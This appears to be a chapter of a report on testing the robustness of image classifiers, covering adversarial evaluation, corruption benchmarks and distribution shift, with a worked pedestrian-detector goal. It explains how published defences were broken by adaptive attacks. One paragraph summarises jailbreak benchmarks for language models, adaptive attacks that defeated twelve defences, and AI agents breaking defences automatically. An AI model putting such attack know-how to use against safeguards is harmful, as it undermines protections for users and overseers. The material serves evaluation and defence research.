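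Training for robustness can make this worse, as *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image into a genuine example of another class. If developers make the network ignore all changes up to a size ε larger than ε*, it will ignore some changes that alter the image's true class. If they choose ε below ε*, the network may still react to larger changes that leave the class unchanged. A measure of distance that avoided both faults would have to place every image closer to the other images in its class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself.

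They demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. Their program took a digit, found the most similar image of a different digit, and moved the original towards it without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then said what they saw. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of the participants agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

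The researchers then tested a network with certified robustness on these images. A proof guaranteed that, for 87% of the standard test images, the network would keep the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the handmade images, its labels matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, and the network kept its original label as guaranteed, even though the digit had become a different one.

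Networks trained to resist attacks did worse than ordinary networks on images that people had relabelled after the pixels were changed. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an ordinary network agreed with the people in 33% of cases, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed in none. The sets of relabelled images were small, but in a further series of networks trained to resist increasingly large changes, agreement with people fell as the size of the changes grew. Even training against changes below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat.

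A change of 0.4 per pixel is enormous for research on photographs, so these percentages do not carry over to a car's camera, but the mechanism may. Tramèr and colleagues note that, for one common measure of distance, the conflict must arise wherever images contain small objects, because a small total change is enough to cover the object. A pedestrian far down the road might occupy 250 pixels in an image of 2 million, or about 0.01%. Training a detector to ignore every change of that size would include training it to ignore the pedestrian.

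Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than undefended ones. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found no method that reduced excessive invariance while preserving resistance to ordinary adversarial examples. A robustness goal should therefore state which input changes must alter the output and which must not, and it should permit only perturbations that leave the true answer unchanged.

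### A goal for a pedestrian detector

The following goal is for a detector that triggers a car's emergency brake in towns. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Part of the goal | Content |
|---|---|
| What must stay stable | The share of pedestrians missed. A miss is a pedestrian in view on the road or at the kerb whom the detector has not reported by the time the car is 30 metres away |
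| Under which changes | Fog with visibility down to 100 metres; sun as low as 5 degrees above the horizon; water drops on up to 5% of the lens; meaningful combinations of these |
| Domain of use | Town streets with speeds up to 50 km/h, in daylight, on wet or dry roads without snow |
| Tolerance | At most 1 pedestrian in 2,000 missed in clear conditions, and at most 1 in 1,000 under any listed change |
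| What must still alter the output | The arrival or departure of a pedestrian, with at most one false alarm in 100 hours of driving |

The 30 metres is based on the stopping distance of a car in town. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If the system needs half a second to react, the car travels 7 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, a cautious figure for a wet road, takes another 19 metres. The total is about 26 metres, which leaves a margin of about 4 metres. A detector for motorways would need a much longer distance, so passing the test for town driving would not qualify it for motorway use.

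The limit on fog has a different purpose, which is to keep the pedestrian visible in the image. At 100 metres' visibility, a person looking at the image can still see a pedestrian 30 metres away, so the correct answer has not changed. In fog thick enough to hide the pedestrian, no detector that relies on this camera could give the right answer, and the car has to slow down or hand over control. ISO counts such a handover as a way to achieve robustness. A tester can check it by measuring how reliably the system recognises conditions it cannot handle. The system also has to recognise snow and respond in the same way, because snow is outside the domain of use.

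The goal sets absolute limits, although ISO's draft also describes a method that compares results in normal and changed conditions and counts a system as robust if the difference stays below a threshold. A detector that is equally poor in clear air and in fog would pass that test. The limit on false alarms rules out a detector that never misses a pedestrian only because it always reports one.

ISO also requires testers to examine each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. Fog, low sun and a wet lens give three single conditions and three pairs. If the developer excludes fog with low sun as too rare and records why, five conditions remain. By the 3/n rule, a limit of 1 in 1,000 means the system must detect 3,000 independent pedestrians without a miss in each condition, or 15,000 in all. The stricter limit for clear conditions requires another 6,000.

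Pooling the conditions would require less testing but could hide a dangerous miss rate in one of them. If 5% of the test cases combined fog with a wet lens, a detector that missed 1 pedestrian in 50 in those cases and none in the others would miss 1 in 1,000 overall.

The goal covers only ordinary changes. A car needs a separate goal for deliberate changes, such as stickers on clothing or vehicles, with a statement of what an attacker can do.

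### Can developers set goals that they are sure to pass?

A developer who writes the goal can choose one that the product already meets. For example, the developer can leave dusk out of the goal if the detector performs poorly then, or set the limit at 1 miss in 100 after measuring 1 in 150.

The usual recommendation is that developers set the goal and justify it before testing. ISO's draft adopts this rule, requiring a threshold "ahead of the assessment" and a documented reason for it. As an exception, a developer that sets no threshold at the start of a project may set one during development, after measuring the system's baseline performance. This is sensible engineering, since nobody knows at the start what a new design can do, but it also lets the developer see roughly how the system performs before choosing the threshold.

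AESIA's method has the same loophole as ISO/IEC's 2021 report. A developer whose system falls short may revise the goals, the experiments or the analysis until the system passes.

Repeated testing can produce a false pass even if the goal never changes. Suppose a detector is just bad enough to fail, but has a 5% chance of passing a test with 95% confidence by luck. If the developer runs ten independent tests and reports the best, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A dated goal therefore needs a record of every attempt, including failures, and new test data after each revision.

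Narrowing the domain after a failure is legitimate if the restriction also applies on the road. A company whose detector fails at dusk may exclude dusk from the goal, provided that the car no longer relies on the detector at dusk, because changing only the document would leave drivers in the same danger as before.

None of this stops a developer from choosing a low standard at the start and keeping to it. The justification has to prevent that, and it can do so only if someone outside the company can read and reject it. Some parts of a goal are easy for an outsider to check, since anyone can recalculate the 30 metres from the car's speed and brakes. But the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 is a value judgement, like any pass mark, and a developer with a product to sell is badly placed to make it alone. Tamponi and colleagues would reduce the developer's freedom to choose its own goal by adding standards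 for particular fields to the general ones.

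## Tests against deliberately altered inputs

A robustness goal for deliberately altered inputs needs a description of the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for researchers who test defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say this description should cover the attacker's aims, abilities and knowledge. In the most common test, the attacker wants any wrong answer, can change each pixel only slightly, and knows everything about the network. The tester plays the attacker by running a program that searches for a change to each test image that causes a wrong answer.

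### What the test measures

Let f be the classifier, x an image with the correct label y, and δ a change to the image. The network is robust on this image if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. The permitted changes include leaving the image unaltered, so an image that the network gets wrong without any attack also counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore cannot be higher than ordinary accuracy.

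The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. Three norms are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures the total change.
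- The ℓ0 norm is the number of changed pixels, however large each change is.

Most published tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, 3,072 values in all. Changing every value by the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget could change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ budget allows. A network can therefore do well under one norm and badly under another.

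Testers usually assume that the attacker knows the network's design, its weights and any defence built into it. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where engineers do not rely on keeping a method secret. The researchers allow a defence to hold a small secret if the owner can easily replace that secret and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The assumption suits cars well, since anyone who buys one can take it apart.

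The attacker's aim affects which errors count. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector, whose developers may worry only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

The test can be useful even where an attack is unlikely, because a deliberate search can find faults that random trials would miss, as with the linear classifier described earlier. If a strong search finds nothing, random disturbances within the same budget are also unlikely to cause a failure. A successful attack is much weaker evidence about accidents, because the harmful change may almost never occur by chance.

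### Why a weak attack flatters the network

At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, from 8 steps darker to 8 steps brighter. That gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions of one image. A single wrong answer shows that the network is not robust on that image, but no tester can try all the versions to show that it is. (For some networks a mathematical proof can cover them all at once.)

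Testers report the share of images for which none of the attacks they tried changed the network's answer. If an attack program changes the answer on 400 of 1,000 images, the tester reports a robust accuracy of 60%. If a better program later changes the answer on another 250, the figure falls to 35%, although the network is the same. As long as the attack stays within the budget, the reported figure can be too high for those images but never too low. Testing more images doesn't fix this, because the 3/n rule covers chance in which images the tester draws, not changes that the search missed.

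This creates an awkward incentive for developers who test their own defences, since a poor search produces a better result.

### How published defences failed

Early defences against adversarial examples performed badly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper, begins its review of them with ten detection methods, all of which Carlini and Wagner evaded.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors claimed that all nine worked against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The gradient describes how strongly the network's error responds to each input value, and most attack programs use it to direct their search. These seven made it useless or misleading, for example by altering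 each image at random before classifying it. The harmful changes still existed, but the usual programs could no longer find them.

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Under attack, four of the six had an accuracy of 0% and the other two had 5% and 9%, while the partly broken one had 55%. The remaining two of the nine defences used adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while training it and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. One of these, by Madry and colleagues, kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and the attacks did not disprove their claims.

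Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has missed something. One is that an attacker with full knowledge does worse than one who knows less. Another is that a larger budget makes an attack less successful. A third is that accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget, even though the attacker can then replace the whole image. Checking for these signs doesn't require inventing a new attack.

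Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist in their 2019 guide. Their main requirement is adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence under test. Existing attack programs were tuned against older defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its robustness. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". They also ask attackers to stay within the limit on input changes that the defence's inventors stated, since breaking the defence with larger changes does not refute the inventors' claim.

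Researchers largely took up the idea of testing defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. To see whether better testing had made defences stronger, they selected 13 recent defences from leading conferences and broke all of them.

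The designs had little in common. One kept only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Another, ME-Net, rebuilt each image before classifying it. Others borrowed error-correcting codes from telecommunications, combined several deliberately different networks, or tried to detect altered images. Using existing techniques, Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the 13 added no robustness compared with an ordinary network. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The inventors of 12 defences accepted the result, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

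A checklist also helps only if people follow it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a later defence, Sabre, whose published evaluation departed from the 2019 advice in seven ways. Its inventors tried no adaptive attack and reported a robust accuracy of 30% for a standard method that actually reaches more than 90%. Correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to defeat the defence.

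### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four search programs with fixed settings, intended to take the choice of attack away from the developer. Three of the programs use the gradient, and the fourth uses only the scores the network gives to each category. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly against all four.

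Using several programs can reveal weaknesses that a single program misses. One network in Croce and Hein's study kept an accuracy of 89% against one program but fell to 0% against another. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a similar case. An undefended face classifier's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0% at a budget of 0.031. A version trained to protect the privacy of its training data kept 88.8% against one of AutoAttack's programs, but also scored 0% against the four together.

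Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8 of those. For the 25 networks tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the median drop was 4 points. In nine separate tests on defences that use randomness, robust accuracy was always lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

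| Defence | Images and ℓ∞ budget | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Keeping only the largest outputs in each layer | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 52.4% | 18.5% |
| ME-Net combined with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| A network by Wang and Zhang | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.9% | 26.9% |
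| A network by Taghanaki and colleagues | MNIST digits, 0.3 | 64.3% | 0% |

The new figures also changed the ranking. A buyer relying on the published results would have preferred Wang and Zhang's network, which scored 20 points higher than the one by Madry and colleagues. Under the common test, Wang and Zhang's network scored 17 points lower. This is good evidence that when developers choose their own tests, the results are hard to compare and can easily make a network look more robust than it is.

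RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has made AutoAttack the standard test for more than 120 models. It fixes the images, budgets, procedure and metric, but sets no pass mark. It also restricts the kinds of network it admits, to keep out designs that hinder the attack's search without making the network more robust. Because AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest robustness figure established for each model.

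Small departures from the protocol matter when the leading models have similar scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out one of the four programs as too weak to threaten the networks it tested. Its figures were about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

### The best networks compared with people

As of July 2026, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of the networks on RobustBench. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set this record in *MeanSparse* (2024) by adding a filter to a network that scored 73.71% without it. The filter suppresses small variations in the signals between layers. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it partly masks the gradient and that an adaptive attack lowers the score slightly, so the true figure is probably a little below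 75%.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced that network and also estimated how well people would do. AutoAttack fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team looked at the altered versions of these images and classified about 64% of them correctly on average. If people also classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, about 15 points above the best network's.

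This is a rough estimate. Three researchers who knew the subject are a small and unusual sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the 7,371 images. The comparison also favours people, because the program had designed the changes to fool the network rather than people.

More importantly, among the altered images that people got wrong, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 (7% of the full test set) no longer showed a recognisable example of the original category. In 39% of these, most of the human participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. The standard budget therefore allows perturbations that change the true answer, which they are supposed to leave unchanged, and a network could score 100% only by giving some of these images labels that no longer fit. When these images are excluded, the estimates rise to 79.5% for the network and 96.5% for people.

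To predict what more computing power would achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many networks of different sizes. They expect robust accuracy to level off near 90%. Reaching the human level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading processors. Better training methods could change this forecast, but larger networks alone are an impractical way to close the gap.

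Robust networks have so far been less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The record holder gets 93.6% of these images right, while the best ordinary network gets 99.5%, so the record holder makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of the difference comes from the networks' designs. Bunzel compared robust networks on this test with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points. A manufacturer would have to weigh these extra errors against the attacks that the training prevents.

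### What a high score leaves open

A robust accuracy of 75% means that an attacker can cause an error on one image in four. That is far from a limit such as 1 missed pedestrian in 1,000, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. A network tested on CIFAR-10 assigns each tiny image to one of ten categories, whereas a detector in a car has to find a distant pedestrian who fills a tiny part of the picture. Robust accuracy also gives every error the same weight, so confusing a cat with a dog counts as much as confusing a truck with a bird.

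Results on larger photographs are worse. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, Amini and colleagues reached 62.12% with a budget of 4/255, half the budget used for CIFAR-10. ImageNet is closer to what a car's camera records, but the task is still to sort single photographs into categories, and errors have no consequences.

The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is an even bigger problem because it excludes large changes to a small part of the image, such as those made by a sticker on a vehicle. It also allows tiny adjustments to every pixel, which would be hard to make without access to the camera's data. Robustness to one kind of change often does not carry over to another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports tests in which the attacker could change only 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, but by any amount. Under the strongest attacks, a network trained to resist small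 ℓ2 changes classified fewer than 15% of the test images correctly, while one trained to resist this kind of attack classified about a third correctly.

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly. They defend the tests because a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, even though a pass guarantees little. This argument is reasonable when an attacker can edit the image file. It is less certain for a camera on a car, where the attacker can alter only the scene. A test for cars would need to set its budget in physical terms, such as the size and position of a sticker, and report results over a range of distances and viewing angles.

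A fixed set of attacks can also overstate robustness at any budget, because a defence may defeat those attacks and no others. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a network that combines its predictions for several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. It scored 61.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but an adaptive attack within the same budget reduced this to about 11%. The study used only 100 test images, but sampling error cannot explain a difference of 50 points.

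They also showed that the original test's weakness was detectable. Testers can modify a network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then count how many the attack program finds. The program from the original evaluation found only 60% of them. A standard could require this check before any result is accepted.

Attackers also make mistakes. In the first version of the re-test, a bug produced changes up to ten times as large as the budget allowed, and one of the defence's inventors found it. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved every altered image and used a separate program to test the defence on them. This precaution could also easily be included in a standard.

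The adaptive attack itself would be much harder to standardise. RobustBench describes adaptive tests as impossible to standardise by definition, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they "cannot be automated". AI agents may weaken that conclusion. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defences without human help. One agent succeeded against 13% of the real defences and another against 21%, although both did far better on simplified exercises. Agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so current ones would probably succeed more often. For now, a standard could at least require an independent team to attempt an adaptive attack and to report how much time and expertise it had.

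Tests of language models have run into the same difficulty. In 2025 MLCommons, an industry consortium, released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model produce output that its safeguards should block. The benchmark grades a model's safety in ordinary use and under attack, and reports the difference as the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models tested did worse under attack. The benchmark's attacks are publicly known, so developers can prepare for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the reuse of such fixed lists and reports that attackers who adapted to each defence wholly or largely defeated 12 well-known defences. Another approach is to estimate what a successful attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in 2026 by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models in this way and finds more than a hundredfold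 difference between the cheapest and the most expensive to defeat.

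## Tests against ordinary changes in conditions

Fog, a new camera or a move to another hospital can lower a network's performance without any attacker. A test against such ordinary changes measures average performance in the changed condition, so unlike an adversarial test, it doesn't need a program to search for the worst permitted change to each image. The tester needs images that represent the condition, the right answer for each image, and a metric.

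### Performance drop

The simplest metric is the performance drop, a system's score in normal conditions minus its score in changed conditions. The threshold method in ISO's draft standard uses this metric.

Suppose fog lowers detector A's accuracy from 95% to 90% and detector B's from 75% to 70%. Both drops are 5 points, so a test that limits only the drop would pass or fail both detectors, even though in fog A is wrong on 10% of images and B on 30%. Measuring the relative increase in errors would be even more misleading. Fog doubles A's errors and raises B's by only a fifth, so B would score better, although A is more accurate in both conditions.

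Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, describe two networks whose accuracy falls when conditions change, one from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points rather than 14. A hospital would do better with the second, which is more accurate both before and after the change. The drop helps engineers find out how a condition affects a network, but they should decide whether to use the network based on its accuracy in that condition.

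### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

Testers can create a changed condition by editing ordinary photographs. The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in poor light), shot noise and impulse noise
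- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with a reference network, AlexNet, an early deep network for images. Let E₁ to E₅ be a network's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ the reference network's. The corruption error is

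CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Here is an example for fog, with invented error rates in per cent:

| Network | No fog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 20 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 230 |
| Reference | 44 | 50 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 330 |

The corruption error for fog is 230/330, or 70%. If the test had only two other corruptions, with errors of 80% and 90%, the mCE would be 80%.

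Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on uncorrupted images before dividing. In the example this gives (230 − 5 × 20) / (330 − 5 × 44) = 130/110, or 118%. The new network makes fewer mistakes at every level of fog, but fog raises its error rate more than it raises the reference's. Similarly, among real networks, errors on unaltered photographs fell by almost half between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks, but relative robustness hardly changed.

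The published results also show how much an average can hide:

| Network | Error on unaltered images (%) | mCE | Fog | Brightness | Frosted glass | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 97 | 97 | 103 | 134 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 75 | 68 | 98 | 94 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 66 | 57 | 89 | 77 |

SqueezeNet's mean corruption error (mCE) is only slightly worse than AlexNet's, but SqueezeNet makes a third more errors on compressed images. That would matter to a company whose cameras send compressed video.

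Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C as showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications, but the mCE is a poor guide to that. It expresses a classifier's errors as a ratio to an old network's, so nobody can compare it with a limit such as 1 missed pedestrian in 1,000. It also gives every corruption the same weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's own definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by how often they occur. Noise and blur make up 7 of the 15 types, and so almost half of the score. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the test has no occlusions, shifts or rotations, and pedestrians half hidden by parked vans are common in towns.

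*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5, the highest severity, because the corruption often hides the object so that even a person could not name it.

### How current models do

ImageNet-C worked as a test of unfamiliar conditions because networks of its time were trained on clean photographs. Many newer models are trained on huge collections of web images, which include blurred, foggy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, and argue that nobody can tell whether these models can handle new conditions or were already trained on the test's corruptions. The test still exposes some weaknesses. In *SwordBench*, the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model trained on web images and their captions, fell visibly under Gaussian noise, starting at severity 3.

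Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models, ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller set, and asked 19 people to sort the same kinds of images into 16 broad categories. The best models did at least as well as the best person on most distortions, and much better on three of the six. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead. The participants saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, and models have improved since, so the results are better evidence of the trend than of the current gap between people and models.

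In one experiment relevant to any standard that publishes its test, a large model was trained further on images with the six distortions.

| Accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitches | Light and dark squares | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| After | 80.6 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 89.8 | 67.4 |

The average rose from 57% to 88%. The purpose was to show that the images were still recognisable, but Li and colleagues suspect that the model learned cues a person would not use. A developer could obtain the same gain before a regulator's test without improving the product in conditions outside the test. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that training on ImageNet-C can fit a network to particular corruptions. An extended version adds ten corruptions, but this helps only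 until developers train on those too.

For models that answer questions about images, accuracy alone may be too coarse a measure. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that moderate degradation sometimes raises accuracy, and recommends also tracking whether a model's confidence still matches how often it is right.

### New photographs of the same things

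Editing images tests only the changes that somebody has thought to program. The alternative is to collect new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, which was meant to differ as little as possible from the first. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period as the original, and repeated the original labelling procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for a wide range of networks, and the best one dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

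Recht and colleagues considered whether developers had tuned their networks to the old test images. If so, the newest networks, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy on the new images. They lost slightly less than older networks, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the difference to how the new images were chosen. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets by selection frequency, the share of people who agree that an image fits its label. Engstrom and colleagues measured these frequencies again and corrected for errors in the original estimates, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. But Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets,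 so harder images do not fully explain the networks' lower scores. A standards body that wanted a new test set every year would face the same difficulty, because a small error in choosing images could change every product's score by several points.

### Moving to another hospital

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, ten datasets in which conditions change as they do in real use, such as with new cameras, countries or hospitals. In one, a network decides whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains a tumour. The data come from five hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Networks averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital they had not seen. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the patches contain a tumour. Koh and colleagues also tested three training methods meant to prevent such losses, but none did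 better than ordinary training on this task.

Koh and colleagues explain why a drop of this kind is hard to interpret. A network trained to find ears of wheat in European fields may do worse in North America because the plants are unfamiliar, or because the ears there grow closer together and are harder for any network to tell apart. To separate the two explanations, a tester can train another network on a mixture of European and American images and test both networks on the same American fields. In the wheat data, the mixed network scored 63.3% and the European one 49.6%, so about 14 points were due to the shift. They did not make this correction for the tumour figures, which compare scores on slides from different hospitals.

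The ten datasets in WILDS are also not a representative sample of real shifts. Koh and colleagues chose shifts that cause large drops in performance and left out several that did not, including one in which networks recognised objects from cars in different locations. WILDS therefore shows that shifts can cause large drops, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined why a network may do worse at hospitals that did not supply its training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

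The higher score was partly misleading, because a network could raise its score on the pooled data by recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861, and another network correctly identified which of the two hospitals had produced an X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network within each hospital separately, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 and 0.733. Its performance in Indiana was therefore no worse than at either training hospital, and most of the apparent drop came from the inflated score on the pooled data.

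To check this explanation, they built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network performed similarly on the Indiana data. When they differed tenfold, it scored higher on the pooled data but not on the Indiana data. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures for that hospital are uncertain. Networks did significantly worse at hospitals outside their training data in three of five comparisons.

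### Does a test score predict performance in the field?

A regulator who relies on a common test needs its scores to indicate how networks perform in conditions outside the test. The best evidence that they do comes from comparing many networks before and after a shift in conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy afterwards. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line once the axes were suitably scaled. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

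| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |

So a network that does better on ordinary test data usually also does better after these shifts. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues give the line as

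new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both in per cent. A network with 80% on the old test should score about 68.6% on the new one.

This linear relationship is of limited use to a regulator because each shift has its own line, and finding it requires testing many networks in the new condition. The formula for ImageNet-V2 can't be used to predict how networks will perform in a hospital that has supplied no data. The line also separates good networks from poor ones better than it separates the best ones from each other. For example, the networks ranked first and fourth on the old test, with 82.9% and 82.5%, both scored 72.2% on the new one.

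The tumour task does not follow this pattern. Among networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, Miller and colleagues found accuracies between about 50% and 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after they averaged ten training runs of each model. A hospital choosing between two such products could not tell from their equal scores which was better, even if one was excellent and the other no better than chance. The linear fit was also poor for some artificial corruptions, such as Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10.

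Later work has found reasons for such failures. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant input features can reverse the relationship, so that networks with higher scores before the shift do worse after it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that a close linear relationship can be a product of averaging. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and searched the shifted data for examples that the best models got wrong. Many of the images they found shared a recognisable meaning, which suggests a real group of cases rather than just the difficult images that any such search will turn up by chance. If such a group were patients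 with one condition, choosing the network with the best average score could harm them.

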